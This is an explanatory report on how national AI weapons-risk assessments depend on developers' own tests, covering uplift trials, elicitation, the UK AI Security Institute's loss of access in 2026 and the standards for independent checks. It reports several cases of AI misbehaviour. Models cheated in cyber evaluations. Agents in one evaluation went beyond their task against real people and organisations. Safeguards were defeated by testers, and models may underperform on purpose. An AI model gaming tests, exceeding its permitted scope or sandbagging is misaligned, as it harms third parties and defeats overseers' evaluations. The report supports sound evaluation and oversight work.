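# National AI weapons-risk assessments that rest on developers' own evaluations

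## What is a national AI weapons-risk assessment, and how do developers' results get into it?

A national AI weapons-risk assessment is a government's written finding on how much the AI models available or developed in its territory could help someone make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, or mount serious cyberattacks. Most of these models are general-purpose systems, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Someone trying to grow a pathogen for a weapon can ask such a model why an experiment failed, just as a biologist can, and the government has to judge how much the answer would help.

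An international reviewer, an expert appointed by an international body, would then examine what the government wrote. But most of the evidence comes from the companies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, wrote that government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". A national assessment may therefore rely heavily on developer-supplied evaluations, which are tests that the model's developer designed, ran or reported.

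### What states have to file at present

As of December 2026, no agreement in force requires states to file such assessments for expert review. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science and technology. UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded its member states of both gaps in December 2026, as The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

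Existing AI treaties and talks deal with other subjects. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which had 21 signatories in June (Council of Europe, 2026), protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It allows exceptions for national security and leaves out national defence, according to *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*, a news article on its signing. The UN talks on autonomous weapons cover weapons that choose their own targets, not AI advice to people who want to make weapons. Those talks ended in November 2026 with an agreement to keep talking (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few jurisdictions have begun to make safety practices legally required, but these are the practices of AI companies.

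Calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons grew in August 2026, after US researchers used AI to design viruses that attack bacteria such as E. coli. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, considers these calls disconnected from reality. Cold War arms control arose from a fear Washington and Moscow shared after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Lewis argues that China and Russia now appear unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States, that an agreement without China would have limited value, and that every additional participant makes agreement harder. These objections apply most strongly to a treaty that limits what states or companies may build. A duty to file assessments would require less of states, because they can describe what they know before they agree on what to forbid. It would still need the United States and China, whose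 companies build almost all the leading models.

Expert review of national assessments is thus a proposal, and anyone who wants to judge it has to work from the nearest existing documents. There are four:

- The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, presents trends from two years of the institute's own tests on more than 30 leading systems.
- The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio and colleagues published in February with guidance from experts whom more than 30 countries and international organisations had nominated, is a synthesis of existing research, including research by developers.
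- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, released on 1 July 2026 to inform a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva, covers AI's benefits and risks in general and leaves military uses out, as the panel's mandate requires.
- The US Department of Homeland Security's report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats went to the White House in April 2024. It is now of historical interest, as an early case of a government writing down a finding of this kind: that AI lowers the barrier to experiments in designing new molecules, as Axios reported in *DHS*.

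None of these is a national assessment filed for international review. The British and American documents come closest to being national assessments, since a government body wrote each of them.

### The vocabulary of testing

Uplift is how much more successful a person is at a harmful task with a model than with other tools, such as web search. People learn from their first attempt at a task, so researchers compare separate groups instead of testing the same person twice. As a harmless example, suppose forty beginners try to grow a yeast culture, twenty with web search alone and twenty with a model as well. If eight people in the search group succeed and twelve in the model group, the success rates are 40% and 60%, and the uplift is 20 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5.

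Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers often use harmless stand-ins in these trials, such as making pharmaceuticals or culturing low-risk bacteria, because a trial on actual weapons work could break national security law or the weapons conventions.

The AI Security Institute found that non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for a virology procedure, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are successes divided by failures, so this does not mean 4.7 times as many successes. If half of the internet group had succeeded, the figure would imply an 82% success rate with a model, but if only 2% had, it would imply about 9%. Those two results would worry a government to very different degrees, and a reader needs the starting rate to tell them apart.

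A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, usually with its refusals and filters reduced or removed. For the yeast case, testers could ask the model a hundred questions about failed cultures and compare its score with microbiologists' scores. The AI Security Institute does this with two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. Specialists with doctorates or similar experience score 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set, and the best models now score considerably higher.

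Developers' evaluations vary in how much effort they take. A developer may only compare a new model with an older one it already judged safe, or test for a single skill that experts think attackers need but lack. A more demanding method is to have novices simulate a long stretch of an attack, with and without the model. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, describes all of these methods as common. A company can use any of them to conclude that a model poses "acceptably low risk".

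Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance in a test, through prompting, tools or further training. If testers give the model in the yeast example a search tool and a few worked answers, its score may rise although the model itself has not changed. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around one leading model and raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. A test result is therefore a minimum estimate of what the model can do, and a low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not try very hard.

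A safeguard evaluation tests how well refusals, filters and monitoring stop harmful use. For example, if a company forbids its homework assistant to give pupils finished essays, testers might pose as pupils, try increasingly persuasive excuses, and time how long it takes to get an essay. In the institute's tests on biological misuse, defeating one system's safeguards took an expert 10 minutes, while defeating those of a system released six months later took more than seven hours. The institute's testers have so far defeated the safeguards of every system they tried.

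It is easy to confuse a model's capability with its safeguards when summarizing results, and doing so is a serious mistake. A high refusal rate is evidence about the filters, but it gives a government very little information about what the model could contribute to a weapon if someone bypassed the filters or stole the model and ran it without them.

Developers publish both sorts of result in a system card (also called a model card or model report), which they issue with the model. The card for a translation model might list its accuracy in twenty languages, the texts its developer tested it on and the dialects it handles badly. For the most capable general models, the card also includes the weapons-related tests, and it is usually the first document a government official opens.

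### From the developer's test to the reviewer's desk

A developer might run the yeast trial before a release, as a stand-in for growing something dangerous. The developer's staff would have the full record, including every exchange between participants and the model, the runs they threw out because the software crashed, the exact version of the model, the time limit, the tools, and whether the filters were on. But the record wouldn't show how participants would do on the dangerous task itself, or what the model would have done with better prompting. The model tested may also not be the one that goes on sale, because developers test at several stages of training.

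The second step is the system card, in which the company writes that people with the model were 1.5 times as likely to succeed as people without it. The card leaves out the raw transcripts and the discarded runs. It may also leave out the group sizes, and without them readers can't judge how strong the evidence is. With twenty people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point difference runs from roughly minus 10 to plus 50 points, so the trial is compatible with no uplift. If each group had two thousand people and the success rates were the same, the interval would be about 17 to 23 points.

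Companies can have good reasons to keep their reports brief, since an attacker could learn from a full description of a dangerous test. Bengio and colleagues found that developers and researchers report biological and chemical results in varying detail and withhold some entirely because they are sensitive. Government testers have the same reason to withhold details. The AI Security Institute publishes mainly aggregated results, does not disclose the details of its high-risk tasks, and identifies the later of the two systems in its safeguard comparison only as "Model B".

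At the third step, an official cites the card in a national finding, perhaps as "available models give novices moderate uplift". This wording omits the figure of 1.5, the model version, the date and the test conditions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI holds that an evaluation has to cover the deployed system, with its tools, surroundings and users, but the official's sentence no longer identifies any system. If a national assessment repeats a developer's result that the government has not checked, the statement is a restated claim.

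Published examples of this compression come from international reports rather than national ones. Bengio and colleagues write in one sentence that AI systems without safeguards gave "substantial assistance", compared with internet access alone, in a recent trial on stand-in tasks for acquiring a bioweapon. They don't name the model there or give the number of participants or the success rates. They cite a 2025 document by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They add that earlier trials had found little or no effect, and that larger studies are needed to confirm the newer findings.

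The UN panel went further in a passage on cyberattacks, which repeats results that Anthropic had published about its Mythos model. One line gives a score of 83.1% on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent must reproduce a known software flaw. The line credits the score to "2026 frontier preview models" instead of one company's model, and it doesn't identify the tester. Leading scientists wrote both reports and had time for review. A ministry with a deadline and two specialists would probably leave out more detail.

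The reviewer comes fourth and may not be able to tell where a result came from. The finding carries a government's name, and unless the official chose to mention it, nothing on the page shows that only the developer ran the test. A paragraph with little detail may also rest on substantial evidence that the government hasn't published. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The same sentence could therefore come from a state with many classified tests or from one that copied a line from a system card.

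The reviewer can write back to the government, and the government can write to the developer. But the developer holds the transcripts and failed runs from its own test, so every request for them ultimately goes to the developer.

Anyone setting up such a review faces three questions. How should reviewers treat a finding that depends on a developer's own claims? Can they identify that dependence from the documents a state gives them? If they trace a finding back to a company's own test, are they reviewing the state's judgement or the company's assessment of itself?

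## Which governments can test models themselves, and what do the others rely on?

Britain and the United States have tested leading AI models for abilities that would help an attacker, and both have published some of the results. Most other governments have published little of this kind. To check a developer's weapons tests, a government needs skilled staff, access to the model before release, the legal power to demand that access, and enough classified knowledge about weapons to judge the model's answers. Even the best-equipped governments are short of at least one of these.

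### What it takes to test a model

A shortage of staff is the easiest gap to close with money. In June 2023 the UK's science and technology department employed one AI researcher. By May 2024 the government's new institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), had more than 30 technical researchers. But headcount is only a rough guide to what an institute can do. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, reaching a goal by a route the testers had not intended. A team that looked only at the final scores could have recorded those runs as genuine successes.

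Money also affects test results. An AI agent uses computing power at every step of a task, so testers cap how much it can use. AISI found that raising the caps changes how hard a task agents can solve and how fast the leading models appear to be improving. An institute that can't pay for long runs will tend to report lower abilities than a richer institute testing the same model.

Access before release matters partly because it gives a government the chance to have serious problems fixed before the model goes on sale. It also matters because a capability evaluation needs an unfiltered version of the model, and the version on sale usually has filters. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, only the developer can provide the unfiltered version.

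The EU has the clearest legal power to test models. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and fine companies that refuse. These powers took effect in August 2026. But the Act applies to models on the EU market, so a developer that offers a model only to American organisations may fall outside it. British law gives AISI no comparable right, but leading developers have voluntarily let it test their models, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

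Classified knowledge is the hardest of the four to acquire. A high score on laboratory questions is worrying only if the questions cover the steps at which would-be attackers fail, and governments keep some of their knowledge of those steps secret. AISI argued in October 2024 that state-backed testers are uniquely able to use such information in their evaluations. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because only nine states have them. Japanese or Canadian officials can measure how often a model answers physics questions correctly, but they would probably have to ask an ally whether its answer about a warhead would work.

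The table below compares ten countries and the EU. A dash marks an item with no confirmed official figure. Some figures date from an institute's launch and may have changed since.

| Jurisdiction and testing body | Staff | Budget | Legal power over developers | Published weapons-related tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | £66m a year (2025) | None; developers take part voluntarily | Many on cyberattacks; some on biology and chemistry |
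| US: CAISSI, formerly CAISI, in the Commerce Department | – | – | Testing is voluntary; export controls can restrict a release | Joint tests with the UK, including Kimi K3 on cyberattacks (2026) |
| EU: AI Office | More than 125 across all its work (2025) | About €9m for outside help with AI safety (2025 tender) | Can demand documents, test models and fine developers | Joint exercise on cyber tasks (2025) |
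| Japan: AI Safety Institute | – | – | 2025 AI law has no penalties | Joint exercise on cyber tasks (2025) |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | About 30 planned at launch (2024) | – | 2026 law requires risk management for the largest models | Joint exercise on cyber tasks (2025) |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute, at a university | – | – | None known | Joint exercise on cyber tasks (2025) |
| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | – | C$50m over five years (2024) | None known | Joint exercise on cyber tasks (2025) |
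| Australia: AI Safety Institute | – | A$29.9m (2025) | None known | Joint exercise on cyber tasks (2025) |
| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | Network of research institutions | – | None known | – |
| France: INESIA | Network of existing agencies | – | EU law, which the Commission enforces for general-purpose models | Joint exercise on cyber tasks (2025) |
| China: network of institutions, including Shanghai AI Laboratory | – | – | Public generative AI services need a security assessment | Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests on cyber, biological and chemical risks (2025) |

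Canada's budget works out at C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of the British figure. The EU's staff total includes lawyers and policy specialists, so it overstates how many people could run a test. The joint exercise that appears in seven rows was a trial meant to improve methods for testing AI agents. AISI describes it as covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. A ministry could learn from it how to set up a test, but would find little in it to cite about weapons risk.

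AISI has published more than any other body in the table, even though it has no power to compel anyone. The Commission can compel a developer to open a model for testing, but the table includes no weapons test by the Commission itself. This may change as the Commission begins to use its powers, which were four months old in December 2026.

Even Britain's public record is stronger on cyberattacks than on biology. In 2026 AISI published at least seven pieces on what models can do in cyberattacks, including evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only two on biology. One dealt with filtering the training data of protein models, and the other tested whether coding agents could rebuild specialised biological software from limited information. Neither measured how much help a general-purpose model gives a novice. Readers who want that measurement have to rely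 on the Trends Report of December 2025, whose data are now at least a year old, or on the developers.

### What governments without their own tests can use

A developer's system card is the easiest source for an official to find, but some governments can also draw on a partner's work. The UK and the US agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share findings, staff and access to models. AISI and its American counterpart then tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published both evaluations late that year. Britain's agreement with Australia, from May 2026, covers best practice in testing and the exchange of research findings. AISI's summary of that agreement doesn't mention access to models, so Australian officials may learn what British testers found without being able to repeat the test.

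Governments can also test models that anyone can download without asking a company's permission, and they can remove the filters themselves. In July 2026 AISI and the American centre jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models.

Testing downloadable models also gives an indirect view of closed ones. AISI found that two recent downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed on cyber tasks about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government with a few capable testers but no access to closed models could therefore estimate roughly what the best closed models could do half a year ago. It couldn't safely extend the estimate to biology, because the comparison covered only cyber tasks. It would also learn nothing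 about the newest closed models, which a national assessment most needs to cover.

### How Britain lost access in September 2026

In September 2026, AISI did not have access to some of the most important new models, even though it had money, staff and almost three years of cooperation with developers.

The US government had begun to intervene in releases earlier in the year. On 26 June OpenAI said it was restricting a new model at the Trump administration's request, as AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported. Over the summer the administration also banned exports of an earlier generation of Anthropic's Mythos models, after the Commerce Department raised concerns that users could bypass their safeguards. The administration later allowed access again.

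Anthropic released two versions of its next model at the start of September. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), offered Claude Fable 5.1 to all its customers from 1 September. It described Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same underlying model with its full cyber and biological capabilities retained, available only with limited access. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to American organisations but not to AISI. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. Anthropic wrote that it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

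British testers could presumably have used Fable 5.1 as any customer could. That would have let them run a safeguard evaluation, but it would not have shown what the model could do with its cyber and biological abilities intact. They needed Mythos 5.1 for a capability evaluation.

The institute still had access to a competitor's model, so the gap in access at that point concerned one company. Jones reported that in the same week the institute tested OpenAI's Astra, which OpenAI itself rated as having a "critical" level of cyber capability.

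On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connected the request with the models launched that week. Those models were already on sale, so AISI could no longer test them before release.

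A senior American official gave Politico two reasons: the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and the developers were American companies. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model, as Stan recounted.

It is not clear whether the White House was also behind Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that the White House order had prompted the decision, but Anthropic made it about three weeks before the request became public. An earlier private request is possible, because the official told Politico that the policy had been to review every new leading model in the US first. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico.

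According to the Telegraph, the administration reversed the request in October, letting developers give AISI early access again. Butcher credited the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Reuters received no immediate comment from Trump's representatives or from either company (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). By early December, AISI had tested two of OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its hardest simulated network, and both had beaten it (Kovacs, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, 2026).

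The episode lasted weeks, and Britain got its access back. Even so, it is strong evidence that being able to test models does not guarantee access to them, because AISI is about as well placed as any foreign tester could be. Bloomberg calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. If a request from the White House could interrupt its work, a smaller institute in a country with less influence in Washington should expect no better. An international reviewer reading a British assessment therefore can't rely on the institute's general reputation and needs to know which models it had tested by the time the assessment was written.

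### A pause in British testing and a secret American framework

AISI had a second problem in the same weeks, caused by its own testing. In August it reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organisations. The testers had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to go beyond their task. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations.

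AISI promised that before resuming its evaluations it would tighten control of internet access, monitor tests as they run, and reconsider how it designs the tests and the environments they run in. It made these changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and on 1 October announced that it could resume most of its evaluation work. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes in detail.

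During September, AISI could not run its riskiest cyber tests even on the models it had. The pause affected only part of its work, and on 28 September it published a study of how GPT-6 Astra behaves in simulated attacks on software suppliers. Anyone writing a national assessment that month would still have had to choose between older British results and newer results from developers. That choice is likely to come up again, because realistic tests of an attacker's tools can go wrong.

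American testing has a different weakness, which is that outsiders can't see its rules. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that asked AI companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The testing framework that followed is voluntary and covers the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. That description doesn't include biological or chemical weapons.

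The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was final, but it did not release the document or the testing metrics, or say when companies would start using the framework (Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

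The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the records and obtained 132 pages. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who received a copy, judged that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

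Security may be a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but the metrics and the start date of testing seem less likely to help an attacker. Without the metrics, a reviewer who reads in an American assessment that a model "passed government testing" can't tell what the model had to do to pass.

Reviewers may also want to know whom the testers answer to, because a test by the state is not automatically free of pressure. In November, the Associated Press found that officials at the American testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). This is not evidence that anyone altered a result. The same question would apply to any government that also wants its AI companies to succeed.

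In the United States, a developer's assessment of its own model helped change government policy without a published check. The Trump administration had dropped AI security reviews as too burdensome. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it began to reconsider after Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly because of its skill at finding software flaws. AISI later published its own evaluation of the Mythos preview and found significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks, which supports at least part of Anthropic's claim.

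### How often do official documents repeat developers?

If few governments can test models, most official statements about AI and weapons presumably repeat what developers have reported. The table below compares this expectation with nine prominent findings from five documents.

The previous section introduced four of the documents as the nearest existing models for a national assessment. The fifth comes from California, used here as an example of a state with no testing body. An expert group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom wrote in June 2025 that evidence of AI's contribution to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks had grown since March, citing the companies' own reporting.

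| Document | Findings counted | Own tests | Other independent work | Developers' tests or statements | Origin unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| US, Homeland Security report (2024) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| California, expert group's report (2025) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| UN panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
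| Total | 9 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The four British findings described in the previous section all come from AISI's own work. One concerns virology protocols, one compares models with specialists, and two concern safeguards. The press account of the American finding, which concerns the design of new molecules, doesn't identify the evidence behind it.

The premise that governments mostly repeat developers' findings is wrong for Britain. It fits the other three groups better, since each of their four findings came from a company. This is roughly what one would expect, because none of the three runs a laboratory for testing leading models.

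Nine findings are far too few to estimate how common restating is, and the way they were chosen biases the result. Two of the four that rest on developers, the UN panel's cyber score and the International AI Safety Report's bioweapon trial, were included because the previous section used them to show how detail gets lost. A complete count of the findings in the International AI Safety Report would include plenty of independent research, because the report synthesizes published work. The column of zeros is misleading for the same reason. Outside groups do test models for dangerous knowledge. The nonprofit SecureBio, for example, has published a test of practical virology skills.

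Another weakness is that only two of the five documents come from national governments, and both governments have testing bodies. A better study would take every national report on AI and weapons from, say, thirty countries and trace each finding to its source. Until someone does this, the claim that most governments repeat developers' findings rests mainly on the inference that a state which hasn't tested a closed model must have got its information from someone else. That inference is good for the newest closed models but weaker for downloadable models, which a ministry or university can test on its own computers.

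### How one company's warning travelled

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models had. The company reserves these safeguards for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had been able to rule out this capability in every previous model. It said it could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4 and was adding the safeguards as a precaution, though it had not concluded that the model had the capability.

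Part of the evidence came from a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic's system card reported an average score of 63% for those who had Claude Opus 4 and 25% for those who had only the internet, a ratio of about 2.5. Each group had eight to ten people, so one or two unusually good or bad plans could move an average noticeably. This is one reason "could not rule out" was a fair description of the result.

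An interim update to the International AI Safety Report made essentially the same point in October 2025, saying that leading developers had strengthened their safeguards as a precaution. In the full report, published in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that multiple developers had released models with additional safeguards in 2025 after they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop such weapons.

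The claim stayed fairly accurate as it was repeated. The February wording still makes clear that the developers could not exclude the danger, and it doesn't turn their uncertainty into a finding that the models are dangerous. But the sentence no longer gives the name of the model, the scores or the size of the groups, and it presents several companies' separate decisions as one trend. An official who relies on that sentence alone could not tell that one of those decisions drew on a trial with about ten people in each group.

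The official would also want to know whether any government had checked Anthropic's warning. AISI's list of publications for 2025 doesn't include a weapons test that names Claude Opus 4. In September 2025 AISI described its voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models, but making safeguards harder to break doesn't measure how much a model could help someone build a weapon. The Trends Report combines results from many systems, and Claude Opus 4 may well be one of them. If it is, the British government has evidence that could support or weaken Anthropic's warning, but an official in another country can't find that evidence in print.

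## What counts as an independent check of a developer's result?

An independent check is work by someone other than the developer that could have shown the developer's result to be wrong. A national assessment could say that an official "reviewed" Anthropic's warning about Claude Opus 4 whether the official spent an afternoon reading the system card or several weeks testing the model. Whether a review counts as an independent check depends on how deep it went and how much control the developer had over it. It helps to judge these separately, because a well-equipped laboratory may have to work on the developer's terms, and a professor with no ties to the company may have only the system card to go on.

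The result also has to be specific enough that a check could show it to be wrong. Officials can try to refute a claim that a model makes people 1.5 times as likely to succeed, but "moderate uplift" fits almost any outcome. Cotra (2026) makes a similar complaint about the risk of losing control of AI in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, saying that companies don't usually make structured claims that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify.

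### Six grades of checking

Checks are graded by depth, from 0 (no check) to 5. The grade belongs to whoever did the work, so if Australia cites a British test, that counts as a check by Britain, not by Australia.

At grade 0, the state repeats the developer's result, for example by copying the factor of 1.5 from the yeast trial described earlier. A reader learns that the developer published this figure, but not whether it is right.

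At grade 1, officials read the developer's documents critically. They might notice that each group had only twenty people, or that the developer's conclusion is stronger than its numbers support. They can't tell whether the numbers are accurate or what the developer left out.

Private documents make this kind of reading more useful. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it had five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic added in the private version that it might plausibly have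 passed that factor. An official with only the public report would have missed that doubt. Both examples concern AI research, but a company could just as easily remove doubts from a section on weapons.

At grade 2 the checkers re-analyse the raw data. Suppose the records of the yeast trial show that 24 people started with the model, and that the developer dropped four of them because their software crashed. If those four count as failures, the success rate with the model falls from 60% to 50%, and the uplift falls from 20 points to 10. METR did similar work at Anthropic in autumn 2026, on the company's own index of model capabilities. It estimated that scores were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but alternative analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Re-analysis can't recover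 data that the company never recorded or didn't hand over, or make up for a badly chosen task.

At grade 3 the checkers run the developer's test again. A repeat can expose a lucky result, a scoring mistake or a condition that the developer forgot to report. It can also mislead when the groups are small. Even if the true success rates were 40% without the model and 60% with it, about one repeat in eight with twenty people per group would show no advantage for the model. The checkers also need a full description of the test. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that evaluators disclose enough for others to replicate their work where feasible. Even an exact repeat will have the same flaw as the original test if growing yeast is a poor stand-in for growing a pathogen.

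At grade 4 the state runs its own test, perhaps with a more difficult organism. This can expose a badly chosen task, and a developer that hasn't seen the test can't have prepared the model for it. But differences between the two results are hard to interpret. If the state finds twice the uplift the developer reported, the cause could be the new task, better prompting, a newer version of the model or a mistake by either side. If the state tested the version on sale, a low score may also be due to the filters.

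At grade 5, the state runs its own test with deep access, including to versions of the model without safeguards. Testers may be able to train the model further on the task, read its reasoning and compare versions from different stages of training. This gives the best picture of what an attacker could do with a stolen model, but it still depends on the testers' skill. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) says its testers had a long way to go before they could claim to have found the most a well-motivated attacker could get from a model. They expected their most thorough tests to take several weeks. They would also have to trust that the company had given them the right model.

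A higher grade doesn't always include the lower ones, since testers with deep access may never see the developer's raw data. Checkers usually need grade 2 or 3 to show that a developer's number is wrong, while grades 4 and 5 are better for showing that the developer's conclusion is wrong. A state that stops at grade 1 can find that the conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence, but it hasn't checked the result itself.

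### Who controls the check

A check's independence depends on who chose the test, who paid for it, who controlled access and who could block publication. The same check can be strong on one of these points and weak on another.

A developer that chooses the test can steer checkers towards tasks its model does badly, which makes the model look safe. OpenAI describes its outside testing as open-ended, with each team using its own methods. That is better than giving teams a finished test, but the company may still decide which capabilities they examine.

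Payment is most worrying when it depends on the findings, or when the checkers hope for more work. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Others want an intermediary between the companies' money and the checkers. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund for assessments, and the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. The federation goes too far in arguing that AI safety claims rely "entirely" on tests by companies or by vendors they select, because the British government selects its own testers.

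Control of access is the hardest condition to meet. Checkers know that the developer decides whether to invite them back, which puts pressure on them even if the developer never threatens anyone. A government without legal powers over the developer is under the same pressure, so a state's test is not automatically independent. The EU's legal power to test models should ease that pressure. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit, welcomed draft EU rules that would let the Commission examine a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and the systems that host it. The rules would also give the Commission every level of access that the company's own employees have.

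A developer that can block publication can mislead readers even if every check is honest. If it commissions five checks and releases only the three it likes, the public sees only good results.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations founded and chaired by the nonprofit Transluce, has tried to turn these concerns into rules. It published a standard and checklist called AEF-1 in December 2025, as listed in Transluce's *Governance*. In September 2026 it published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than a hundred people signed. The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose their conflicts of interest, their methods and the terms of their access. They also say that leading AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no payment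 should depend on the findings, which leaves room for an ordinary fee.

The strongest criticism of the standard concerns personal ties. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard cannot address evaluators' hopes of future access. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traces links between the forum's members and the AI industry through donors and former staff. Because of such ties, an evaluator's statement that it met the standard doesn't settle whether it was independent, though the ties don't show that any finding is wrong.

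### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes the most detailed published scale for checks of this kind, with four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading developers. At higher levels, auditors see more information and accept fewer claims without checking them. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all test models themselves, helped write the paper.

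| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Example conclusion | What it misses | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Auditors' own tests for dangerous capabilities; some attempts to break safeguards | Three weeks of testing found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | Capabilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
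| 2: moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's inner workings; all safeguards removable; samples of training and test logs; staff interviews | Repeating a sample of the company's tests; looking for models that underperform on purpose | Auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in systems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
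| 3: high | Several years | All models, training data, decisions and relevant staff | Continuous monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
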